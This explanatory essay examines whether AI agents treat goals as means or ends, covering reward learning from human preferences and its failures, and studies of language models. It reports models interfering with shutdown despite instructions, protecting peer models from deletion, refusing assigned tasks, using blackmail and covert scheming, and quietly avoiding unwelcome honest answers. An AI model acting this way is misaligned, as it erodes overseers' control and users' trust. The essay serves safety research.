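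This persistence is stronger than that of the key and shield collectors in one respect, because it survived a long period of further learning. But the retraining mazes contained only the new goal, so the agents could not reach the old object and find that it no longer earned reward. A forecast that it was valuable would therefore also have survived. The agents' consistent choices do not distinguish a value from a forecast either, since an agent with stable forecasts would also rank objects consistently. Both objects had directly earned reward at some stage, so neither began as merely a means.

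In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B would go after a key it did not need. The model had to reach a goal square on a grid, using a text map and instructions that explained the symbols for keys and doors. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

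The key did attract the model, but only weakly. The model made the best available move about 97 per cent of the time, and only around 2 moves in 100 were detours towards the key. In another grid, which had two equally short routes to the goal, it picked up the key on one of them in 67.3 per cent of runs. This may not have been a mistake, because picking up the key added no extra steps and instructions that mention keys and doors give some reason to think a key might be needed. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone cannot establish an agent's goals. They also examined the model's internal activations and recovered a rough map of the grid and some of the moves it was planning.

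## Can one person's belief about means become a machine's goal?

In the maze experiments, programmers wrote correct reward functions and the agents still chased useless keys. For many tasks, though, nobody knows how to write a correct reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but few could define one in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Developers therefore often have a machine learn the reward function from people's choices. Those choices depend on what people believe as well as what they want, and the machine may store both as reward.

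### Learning a reward function from choices

Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. The person picked the better clip, typically within five seconds. A neural network then learned to give each moment a reward, so that the total reward in each clip predicted which one people would pick. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person picks the first clip is

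P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

With totals of 2 and 1, the predicted probability that a person picks the first clip is 0.73. If people pick it more often than that, training widens the gap between the totals. Meanwhile, the agent learns to collect as much predicted reward as it can.

A clip's "partial return" is the total reward within it, excluding everything after the clip ends. The method assumes that people also ignore what happens afterward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found the same assumption in nearly all recent work of this kind.

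Alice, who chose vegetables over ice cream in front of her AI assistant, may not fit this assumption. Suppose she dislikes vegetables and eats them only for her health. Eating them is worth −1 to her and eating ice cream is worth 2, but she expects vegetables to bring her 5 more in later health. Her totals are 4 for vegetables and 2 for ice cream, so by the formula she picks vegetables about 88 per cent of the time. An assistant that assumes she ignores the future has to explain her choices by the meal alone. It will conclude that eating vegetables is worth 2 more to her than eating ice cream, when it is worth 3 less.

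Real people do seem to choose partly by what they expect to happen. In the racing game Enduro, Christiano's labellers tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. This helped the agent do better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. The results were worse in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The researchers told labellers to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but in Pong and Breakout the labellers cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points. The machine learned from them to treat hitting the ball, a means of scoring, as an end. Under its learned reward function, it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted.

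### How much mixing does it take?

Marklund and colleagues call this mixture of present and expected reward the conflation of reward and value, and they give it a precise definition. Let r be the true reward function, r̂ the proxy and V* the value function under the best policy. The proxy conflates reward and value to degree β if

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

for some positive number c, some constant k and some β above 0 and no greater than 1. The c and k are there because multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which policy is best. When β is close to 0, the proxy is almost the true reward function. When β is 1, the machine treats the value function itself as the reward function.

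Marklund and colleagues constructed an example with three states to show that even a small β can make an agent behave very differently from how people would, although it earns reward for being where people want it to be. The states can be pictured as a hall, a room with a key and an open chest. Each step in the hall earns 0. An agent that tries to leave the hall reaches the key room with probability ε and otherwise stays in the hall. Each step in the key room earns −1. From there the agent can stay or go on to the chest, which earns M and sends it back to the hall.

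Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends 15 steps in the hall on average, then one in the key room and one at the chest. It earns 19 every 17 steps on average, or about 1.12 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to stay in the key room forever, which earns −1 per step.

If a proxy reward of x replaces the −1 and the other rewards stay the same, the agent earns x per step by staying in the key room and (x + 20)/17 per step by going round. Staying is better if x is above 1.25, a sixteenth of the reward for the chest. An agent that maximises the proxy will then never open the chest again, and its true reward will be −1 per step. A longer wait in the hall lowers the proxy reward needed to keep the agent in the key room. If leaving took 100 steps on average, 0.2 would be enough.

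Expressing this in terms of β requires the values of the states. Marklund and colleagues judge policies by average reward, so they measure a state's value by how much more reward the agent can expect to collect from there than it would at the average rate. The key room is worth 16.76 (15 × 19/17) more than the hall, because an agent already in the key room avoids an average wait of 15 steps. The table sets the hall's value to zero and shows the proxy rewards for several degrees of conflation.

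| Degree of conflation | Hall | Key room | Chest | Proxy average for going round | Proxy average for staying with the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (true reward) | 0 | −1 | 20 | 1.12 | −1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.78 | 19.89 | 1.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 1.66 | 19.83 | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| 1 (value as reward) | 0 | 16.76 | 18.88 | 2.10 | 16.76 |

The policy that maximizes proxy reward changes when β passes about 0.126. At every degree of conflation in the table, the chest has a higher proxy reward than the key room. The agent stays with the key because it can collect that smaller reward on every step, but must wait a long time between chests. A potential-based bonus would not have this effect, because the agent would lose it again on leaving the key room.

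### What the theorems assume and prove

Marklund's main theorem generalises this calculation. For any degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, any policy that is best by a proxy with at least that much conflation will earn a true reward of −1 per step in the three-state example. The proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². When β is 0.1, that means an ε below 1/30 and a chest worth more than 900. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since at an ε of 1/30 a chest worth 20 is enough to keep the agent with the key. But the same β does no harm in the table, where ε is 1/15, so how much conflation is dangerous depends on the environment.

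A separate theorem explains how learning from choices can produce such a proxy. It assumes that a person compares single steps from the same starting state, such as staying in the key room and moving on to the chest. The person scores a step from s to s′ by the reward at s plus the value they place on s′, but the learner assumes they add the rewards at s and s′. Since both steps start at s, the reward at s cancels out. The person's choice therefore depends only on the difference in value between the two destinations, which the learner mistakes for a difference in reward.

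With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states directly or indirectly, the learned reward function is the person's value function plus a constant. The theorem holds even if the person's value function is inaccurate. If someone wrongly believes that an empty cupboard leads to a chest, the learner will assign reward to the cupboard.

The last of the three theorems applies this result to the hall, the key room and the chest, and assumes the person's values are correct. A learner that assumes partial return will then produce a proxy whose best policy is to stay in the key room whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is 1/15, this threshold is only about 1.08. So a machine can acquire the wrong goal from someone with no false beliefs, because it learns that being near the key is good in itself when the person rightly thinks the key is useful.

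Both theorems about learning assume an ideal dataset and people who choose exactly as the model describes. With longer clips, the learner would recover a mixture of reward and value instead of the value function alone. Marklund and colleagues say severe misalignment would also follow in that case, but they don't prove it.

### When the example might apply elsewhere

Marklund and colleagues use their example to identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to conflation. The environment must have high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often, like the chest. It must also have high-value states that the agent can visit often but whose true reward is far below average, like the key room. They point out that their main theorem covers only the three-state example, and that a real learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The conditions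 are therefore a plausible guide to where trouble may arise, but the paper does not prove that they hold in general.

Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a therapist may ask a patient to hold off washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. Suppose a machine learns its reward function from choices between transcripts of such sessions, and that function comes to reward each short period of abstaining. Because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, the machine may do best by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues accept that a company would notice and fix this fault, but they think the machine might then settle on some other step of the treatment.

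In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent playing Montezuma's Revenge stayed at the top of a ladder. The agent has to use the ladder to get a key, which it needs to complete the level. By Marklund's account, it cannot return to the goal after completing the level, but it can stay on the top rung indefinitely.

The agent's behaviour fits the theory well, but probably no one's beliefs about the ladder caused it. Ibarz and colleagues found these failures when they took reward functions from successful runs, froze them and trained new agents on them. In most of their experiments a program chose between clips, always picking the one with more game reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the runs with human labellers did badly, so the frozen function almost certainly came from the choices of the program, which had no expectations about what the ladder would lead to.

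The ladder may have gained its reward by appearing next to the key. A clip that shows the agent taking the key also shows what the agent did just before, and Ibarz and colleagues note that their learned functions were imprecise about exactly when a reward occurred. This is closer to Mill's explanation of the miser, in which money becomes pleasant by accompanying other pleasures, than to Alice's choice of vegetables. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* cites a finding by Christiano and colleagues as evidence that people choose by anticipated reward, but a similar doubt applies there. Christiano's team suggested that their learned function rewarded any behaviour that usually came before high reward, yet a program made the choices in the experiment they were discussing. The ball-hitting in Pong and Breakout is better evidence that people's views about means can become a machine's goals.

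Updating the reward function during training, instead of freezing it, may be a partial remedy. When labellers kept comparing clips while the agent was learning, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw its performance drop temporarily, but they found no lasting exploitation of the learned function. Once an agent spends much of its time on a ladder, clips of it doing so appear in the comparisons, and the labels can lower the ladder's reward. This works only if labellers recognise that the behaviour is useless, which is much easier in an Atari game than in a long course of therapy.

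### An agent that ought to shut down

Marklund and colleagues also use conflation to make an unusual argument about why a machine might resist being switched off. In the familiar argument, staying on is a means, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine is running. A robot that is off cannot fetch the coffee, for example. Such a machine doesn't have to value its own survival, and it would have no reason to resist if staying on stopped being useful.

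In Marklund's version, the person wants the machine to shut down, so steps towards shutdown, such as saving files and closing programs, have high value as means. If the machine learns to treat that value as reward, it receives reward for each step but none once it is off. If it can repeat the steps, and gives enough weight to later rewards, it gets more reward by preparing indefinitely than by shutting down.

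The argument has the same structure as the three-state example. The preparations correspond to the key room, and the shutdown corresponds to a chest that the agent can open only once. The argument is hypothetical and does not explain any of the shutdown tests on language models, which need separate evidence. A machine of this kind would look very cooperative at first, since it would eagerly begin every shutdown. Telling it that staying on serves no further purpose would not change its behaviour, because it isn't staying on for a further purpose.

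### Judging the decision instead of the reward

If people do not choose by partial return, a learner needs a better model of how they choose. Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They illustrated this with two clips of a fast-moving car. In one, the car is heading straight for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher partial return because the scrape in the second carries a penalty. Most people would surely prefer the second.

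Knox and colleagues' model uses the "advantage" of an action, which is the value of taking that action minus the value of the best action available in the same state. The best action has an advantage of zero, and any worse action has a negative one. The sum of the advantages in a clip is its cumulative advantage, and they call the negative of this sum "regret". They collected people's choices about clips from a small grid world and found that regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. The reward functions they learned using regret also tended to produce better policies.

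Mistaking advantage for reward is less dangerous than mistaking value for reward. In a predictable world without discounting, the advantage of a step from s to s′ is r + V*(s′) − V*(s), apart from a constant when value is relative to an average. This is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, so using it as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. Knox and co-authors studied this mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023). According to Marklund and colleagues, the agents still did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned function only approximated the advantage.

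Cumulative advantage has a different weakness when the person has false beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, by Marklund and Van Roy, describes someone who wants a robot to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. She wrongly thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right. She therefore prefers a clip in which the robot moves left. A learner that knows the grid does not wrap around, and assumes she knows it too, explains her preference by inferring a large reward on the left, so her false belief about the route gives the machine a goal she never had.

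### Learning the goal and the expectation separately

Marklund and Van Roy's proposed cure is to have the machine learn the person's expectations as well as their goals. It scores each clip by its bootstrapped return,

r(s₀, a₀) + r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

The r terms are the rewards for the states and actions in the clip, and V(s_T) is what the person expects to follow from the clip's last state. The machine estimates both r and V from the person's choices. V can be wrong, because it represents only what the person expects.

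The machine can separate the two because V depends only on where a clip ends. Suppose Alice's assistant shows her two evenings that would leave her equally healthy, one with vegetables and one with ice cream. Her expectations about health cancel out, and she picks the ice cream about 95 per cent of the time. The assistant can infer that eating vegetables is worth 3 less to her than eating ice cream. Combining this with her earlier choices, it can work out that she expects vegetables to bring 5 more in later health.

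Marklund and Van Roy justify the model by two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences between complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that the person imagines how events will continue after any clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. In the futures they imagine, a clip can affect what happens for a while but not how often each state occurs in the long run.

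These axioms imply that some pair of functions r and V fits the person's choices between clips, and that in any pair that fits, r expresses what the person wants. This holds even if the future the person imagines is completely wrong. A false picture changes V and can shift every reward in r by the same amount, but it does not change how r ranks futures.

They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One understood the grid. The other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so valued all four corners highly. The two made different choices, but the machine recovered the same reward function from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reach an error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for a world of 25 squares, given that Ibarz and colleagues used at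 most 6,800 in each Atari experiment. They made the test hard on purpose by leaving out pairs of clips that ended on the same square. In a further test, using only such pairs made learning faster, especially when the person's expectations strongly influenced their choices.

The next table shows when each method would recover what the person wants, given unlimited data and an accurate model of how the environment works.

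| How the person really chooses | Machine assumes partial return | Machine assumes cumulative advantage | Machine assumes bootstrapped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage | Only if the person's beliefs are true | Only if the person's beliefs are true | Only if the person's beliefs are true |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

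Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the other two models in every row, and it covers partial return as the special case where V is zero everywhere. But it doesn't help when a person has false beliefs and chooses by cumulative advantage, because they judge an action by where they believe it leads, even if the clip shows it leading somewhere else. If someone still approves of the move to the left after watching the robot bump into the wall, the machine has little chance of separating their goal from their belief.

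It is still uncertain which row describes real people. Knox's experiment is evidence against partial return, but it does not decide between the other two models. In a predictable world that the person understands, cumulative advantage equals the bootstrapped return minus the value of the clip's starting state. The two models therefore predict the same preference between any two clips that start in the same place. The simulated people in Marklund and Van Roy's test followed the bootstrapped model by design, so their choices can't show whether real people do. The bootstrapped model also assumes that the person's expectations about the future stay fixed. Someone who learned from a clip that the grid does not wrap around would break this assumption, even though they had become better informed.

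### A mistake that changes kind

Suppose Alice eats vegetables for her health, but they do nothing for it. Her mistake is a belief error, and when her doctor corrects it, she goes back to ice cream, as Hume would have predicted. The assistant that learned from her old choices by partial return has the same facts available, but they don't affect its reward function, which rewards vegetables whether or not they improve her health. It may understand nutrition better than Alice ever did and still serve her vegetables. Relative to what Alice wants for its own sake, the assistant has a value error, which it acquired from her false belief.

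Correcting Alice's belief doesn't correct the assistant unless the developers collect new choices and train the assistant on them. If the assistant had learned by bootstrapped return, it would have treated her mistake as a forecast, which it could have replaced with a better one of its own without changing what it took her to want.

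## Do language models treat survival, resources and approval as means or as ends?

Developers train language models partly on people's choices between answers, which is how Alice's assistant came to value vegetables. Such a model has no table of rewards to inspect, but researchers can ask it thousands of times which of two outcomes it prefers. They can then look for the pattern they would expect if the model wanted something as a means.

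### The instrumentality test

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and seeing global poverty fall by 10 per cent, and asked which they preferred. They put each question in both orders, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter every time. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that this formula matched the model's choices as closely as possible:

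P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the average utilities differ by 1 and each σ² is 0.5, the model should pick the outcome with the higher average about 84 per cent of the time.

For the instrumentality test, the team wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the good ending 70 per cent of the time and the other only 20 per cent. If a model wants the starting states only for what they lead to, their utilities should follow from those of the endings:

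U(start) = p × U(good ending) + (1 − p) × U(bad ending)

This is a value function with all the reward at the end. For each scenario, the researchers found the two final rewards that came closest to reproducing all four of the model's utilities and called the remaining gap the instrumentality loss.

One scenario involves working hard for a promotion. The utilities in the table are invented to illustrate the calculation. The realistic odds of promotion are 70 per cent for someone who works hard and 20 per cent for someone who takes it easy. The last column swaps these two odds.

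| State | Model's utility | Best fit with realistic odds | Best fit with swapped odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working hard | 7 | 7 | 3.1 |
| Taking it easy | 2 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Promoted | 10 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Not promoted | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

A pair of final rewards fits perfectly with realistic odds, but with swapped odds no pair fits exactly, and the best one is off by about 4 points for each starting state.

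Mazeika and colleagues found that the loss fell substantially as models became more capable. It was much higher when the researchers used unrealistic odds, such as hard work making a promotion less likely. They conclude that larger models value some states as means to an end.

But a model could pass this test even if it had come to like hard work for its own sake. If it liked hard work exactly as much as the chance of promotion once justified, its utilities would still be 7, 2, 10 and 0. This is the complete conflation of reward and value that Marklund and colleagues describe, and a single set of ratings cannot reveal it. To tell Mara from Joel, someone has to change what the means leads to and see whether the rating changes too.

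Whether the unrealistic odds did this depends on whether the models were shown them. If the researchers changed the odds only in their own calculation, the result shows that the models' ratings reflect how the world really works, so the good fit isn't an accident of the method. If the models read that hard work would hurt their chances and still rated it highly, either they were behaving more like Joel or they didn't believe what they read.

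A model could also have learned the whole pattern from text. People write as if hard work has some value and a promotion has more, and a model that reproduces their attitudes will give ratings with an instrumental structure whether or not it is pursuing a goal. The result also pools 20 scenarios, so it doesn't show how models regard survival, money or approval in particular.

### Do the ratings mean anything?

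Nobody appears to have repeated the instrumentality test on newer models, but several teams have examined the kind of ratings it depends on.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika's list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, then compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 41.3 per cent of the time without a reasoning step and 58.6 per cent with one. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1 and 74.3 per cent, so coherence did not always increase with size.

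This is a strict standard, since a dip from 50 to 48 per cent between two neighbouring versions counts as a failure. The versions also appear to leave out the outcomes about self-preservation and power. Even so, the result weakens the instrumentality test, because if a model's rating of a promotion depends heavily on what the promotion is compared with, there may be no stable end that hard work could be a means to.

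Context may also matter. Mazeika and colleagues found that placing the questions among software engineering logs barely changed GPT-4o's ratings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), however, reports that a model's deployment setting changes how it ranks countries.

By contrast, *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models had more consistent preferences. The study made 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. More capable models less often preferred task A to B, B to C and C to A (correlation −0.67). Both findings could be right, because a model can avoid such cycles among different tasks and still respond erratically to small changes in one outcome.

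A consistent preference may also have no influence on what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write something, such as an essay or a grant abstract, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The outcome was among those the model rated highest in one version and among the lowest in the other. Other language models judged the writing without knowing which version it came from.

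A model that wanted the outcome could help bring it about by writing well. But judges preferred the work done for the favoured outcome only 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the models were simply told to make an effort, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time, so the models could have done better.

This does not show that the models placed no value on these outcomes. They may not have believed the sponsor was real, in which case they had no reason to think that better writing would achieve anything. They may also have failed to connect the prize with the effort, a planning error like that of Raz's car buyer. Another of Zhou and Ackerman's results suggests that the models did not simply ignore the sponsor. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, the models wrote worse than when there was no sponsor, and the judges preferred their work only 40.5 per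 cent of the time. However, that could be a trained reaction to harmful topics.

Some preferences affect behaviour and have no obvious further purpose. Wang and colleagues offered models a choice between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other, such as converting 40 or 80 temperatures. Among tasks with equally long outputs, the models chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Since developers presumably want models to do tedious work, Wang and colleagues think nobody trained this preference on purpose.

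A dislike of tedium looks like a terminal preference because it doesn't seem to serve any further goal. But a model might choose a list of 40 conversions over one of 80 because it expects to make more mistakes on the longer list, in which case the choice would be a means of getting the answers right.

### Money, power and keeping the same goals

The evidence on resources is thinner. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power each would give an AI and compared these scores with the models' utilities. Models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, and this preference did not grow with capability. More capable models mostly disliked coercive power.

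These correlations do not show why a model favors an outcome that brings power. One item on the list was becoming chief technology officer of Google, which brings influence but also interesting work and the chance to do some good. A model could rate that outcome highly without valuing power, either as a means or as an end.

The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 immediately and a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a sum falls quickly over the first months of waiting and more slowly after that. People tend to discount money in the same way, but they need money to live, and a model answering a test question cannot spend it. GPT-4o may have been reproducing a human attitude to money without valuing money as a means or as an end.

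Free time might be a better test, since an agent that wanted resources for their own sake could use it to collect some. Wang and colleagues gave models tools for running programs and searching the web and told them to do whatever they liked. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. None of this looks like hoarding, but the models had little worth collecting in a session of ten turns with four tools.

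Mazeika's team also asked how models would rate a future in which one of their preferences had reversed. The more capable models were more opposed to large reversals. They may oppose them without valuing stability for its own sake. For example, an agent that cares about reducing poverty has a reason to keep caring about it, because a later version that had stopped caring would do less to reduce it. The team adds that its result does not show models actively resisting changes to their values.

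### Staying on to finish the task

Staying on helps with almost any task, so resisting shutdown is not by itself evidence that a model wants to survive. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this resistance in more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In each trial, the model had a few simple arithmetic problems to solve. Partway through, it learned that its machine would shut down when it asked for the next problem, before it could finish.

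Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with the shutdown to complete the task. How often they did so depended on the model and on how strong and clear the instruction to allow the shutdown was. Even when explicitly told not to interfere, some models did so in up to 97 per cent of trials.

Researchers at Google DeepMind looked for the cause in the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote down before acting. When they warned it in advance to accept a shutdown, it complied immediately in 84 per cent of trials. In the rest, its reasoning included statements that it needed to complete the problems or avoid losing its work. The user had asked it both to solve the problems and to accept the shutdown, and the reasoning showed uncertainty about which instruction took priority. It also often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

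The researchers then told the model that accepting the shutdown took priority over everything else, and it complied in all 1,000 trials. It also complied in all 1,000 trials when they added that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. A model with a strong desire to survive should have complied less often after that addition. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

In another version, the models received the shutdown notice only after they had submitted their answers. This is close to an outcome devaluation experiment, because staying on no longer helped with the task. All three models complied in every trial, even without the clearer instruction. So the models seem to have treated staying on as a means in this experiment.

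A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches AI safety courses, repeated part of both studies with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's original prompts and in none of 100 with Google DeepMind's clearer wording. No resistance in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and the project tested only one model.

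The Palisade and Google DeepMind teams agree more than their headlines suggest. Neither thinks a general drive to survive is the main cause of the resistance, and the title of Palisade's paper attributes it to unfinished tasks. Their results differ on how reliably a clear instruction stops the resistance. Google DeepMind's researchers also accept that models may have a mild preference for survival that this experiment would be too noisy to detect.

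If survival was only a means, the models' mistake could still have been in their beliefs or in their values. A model that misjudged which instruction mattered more had a false belief about what the user wanted, and the clearer wording corrected it. A model that resists despite a clear instruction might have a different false belief, such as that the notice is part of the puzzle, or it might value finishing the task more than doing what the user asks.

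That last possibility would be a value error, though not one about survival. Training rewards models for completing tasks because users usually want them completed. A model could therefore come to treat finishing as an end rather than a means of serving users, while still treating survival only as a means of finishing.

Emphasis on the task may also explain why models in earlier experiments used blackmail and other covert methods to avoid shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind research published in March 2026 traced this behaviour largely to prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, the risk fell to almost nothing.

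### Survival as part of a role

A model may also defend itself because a prompt has cast it as the system at risk of being replaced. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether a new system should replace the one in use. Several models, when cast as the system in use, strongly resisted replacement until the new system was exceptionally better. When cast as the new system, the same models favoured replacement almost as soon as the new system had an advantage. Their judgments as neutral judges fell somewhere in between.

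The neutral judgements help to rule out the innocent explanation that the system in use was correctly accounting for the drawbacks of switching. Those drawbacks were the same in every version, so they cannot explain why the verdict changed with the role.

Yet the same network produced arguments for keeping the old system and for replacing it, depending on which system's role the prompt assigned it. If it had a goal of surviving, the goal came with the role. The role may also have changed the model's beliefs. People whose jobs are at risk can sincerely think that replacing them would be a mistake, and a model trained on what people write might reproduce that opinion.

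Mentioning another model can have an even larger effect. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports an experiment in which models made decisions about their own shutdown. GPT-4o chose to preserve itself 1 per cent of the time when no other model was mentioned and 43 per cent of the time when one was. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 2 and 83 per cent. The very low rates without a peer are hard to reconcile with a strong, general desire to survive, which should have appeared in both conditions.

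Kahn describes a similar result from a University of California team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. Gemini 3 Pro resisted its own shutdown 31 per cent of the time when a peer was present and 1 per cent when it was alone. Gemini 3 Flash's written reasoning included a concern that its peer would "lose its partner". If that reasoning reflects the real cause, the model was again treating its own survival as a means, this time to another model's welfare.

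In the main experiments, Song's team asked seven models to assess another model or look after its files, tasks that would have led to the other model's shutdown if done properly. All seven sometimes protected it, although the team did not mention protecting it or stress the task's importance in the prompts. They even protected models they had got on badly with, though less often.

The team does not know why the models acted to protect other models from shutdown. It suggests that they might be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, applying what they learned about harm too widely, or acting on a genuine motive to preserve other models. If a model wants to prevent harm and wrongly thinks that shutdown harms its peer, it has a belief error, but if it would protect its peer even if it thought shutdown harmless, it has acquired a new end.

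Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the first description better than the others, at least in what it wrote. It openly refused tasks that would shut down its peer, called completing them "harmful", and argued that the peer deserved an appeal first.

Anthropic trains its models to follow a document it calls a constitution, and one of its rules may have contributed. The rule is that Claude should not help with actions that would "harm others". Kahn thinks the context suggests that "others" means people, but Claude may have applied the rule to software as well.

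The constitution also says that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) of models it no longer offers. Kahn suggests that this might give Claude the idea that preventing deletion is an important goal, although the document does not tell Claude to preserve itself or other models. The promise could also have the opposite effect, because a model that believes Anthropic will keep its weights has less reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its later goals. The constitution describes what Anthropic intends, but Claude may learn something else from it.

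### Approval

Approval could easily turn from a means into an end during training. Developers want models to help people, and people usually approve of help, so approval is a convenient sign that an answer was useful. But people also approve of flattery. A model that flatters its users may wrongly believe that flattery helps them, or it may have learned to seek their approval whether or not doing so helps them.

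Wang and colleagues found a quieter relative of flattery, which they call covert sycophancy. They let the 20 models choose which of two questions to answer and compared the choices with 15 features of the questions. One feature was how likely the person asking was to find an honest answer unwelcome. The models strongly avoided questions that scored high on this feature. The effect was −310 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare strengths. By the formula for that scale, a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one with probability

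1 / (1 + 10^(310/400)) ≈ 0.14

or about one time in seven.

A mistaken belief that flattery helps cannot explain this, because a model that picks the other question does not flatter anyone. It might still avoid the question because it believes an honest answer would do no good. But the analysis held constant each model's own rating of how helpful an answer to each question could be, along with the other features. The models generally preferred questions where they could be very helpful, yet they avoided unwelcome truths even when they rated the possible benefit the same.

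That counts against the idea that the models simply misjudge what helps, though not decisively. The ratings concern how helpful an answer could be, and a model may doubt that its own answer would be that helpful. The questions may also differ in ways the 15 features don't capture. The models preferred questions written in a distressed tone, so they were not avoiding unhappy people in general.

The result also does not prove that the models want approval. Training may have taught them to steer away from certain kinds of question out of habit, without any aim. Wang and colleagues suspect that feedback from human raters first produced open flattery, and that the tendency has since become hidden. They could not check this because they had no access to the models from before that feedback.

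Telling the model that the person asking wants the blunt truth would not show whether it had avoided the question out of concern for them or only to please them. Either motive would now give it a reason to answer.

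## Which tests tell a false belief from a changed goal, and where do they fail?

A test can tell a false belief from a changed goal only if the two would lead to different behaviour. Watching Mara and Joel in a house full of chests doesn't help, because they both pick up keys. Finding out how badly each wants another key may not help either.

### Two agents and the price of a key

Suppose that agent A gets a reward of 1 for each chest it opens and believes that an extra key will let it open one more chest with probability p. Agent B gets a reward of k for each key and nothing for chests. Each agent will give up as much reward for a key as it expects the key to bring, so A offers up to p and B offers up to k. If p and k are both 0.3, the offers are the same, and selling the agents a key would not tell them apart.

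If the reward for a chest doubles, A expects 2p, or 0.6, from a key and raises its offer, while B still offers 0.3. If both agents learn that no chests remain, A stops buying keys and B keeps buying them. The table lists three other changes that would distinguish the two agents.

| What changes | A's highest offer for a key | B's highest offer for a key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.3 |
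| Both agents learn that no chests remain | 0 | 0.3 |
| Opening a chest stops earning reward | 0 | 0.3 |
| Both agents know they already have more keys than they can use | 0 | 0.3 |
| Somebody opens all the chests for them | 0 | 0.3 |
| The reward for a chest doubles | 0.6 | 0.3 |

These offers do not show that either agent has made a mistake. If three in ten extra keys do open a chest, A's original offer is correct. A has a belief error only if its estimate differs from the true chance, which someone would have to measure separately. B has a value error only if, say, its designer wanted open chests and did not care about keys.

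### What each answer would show

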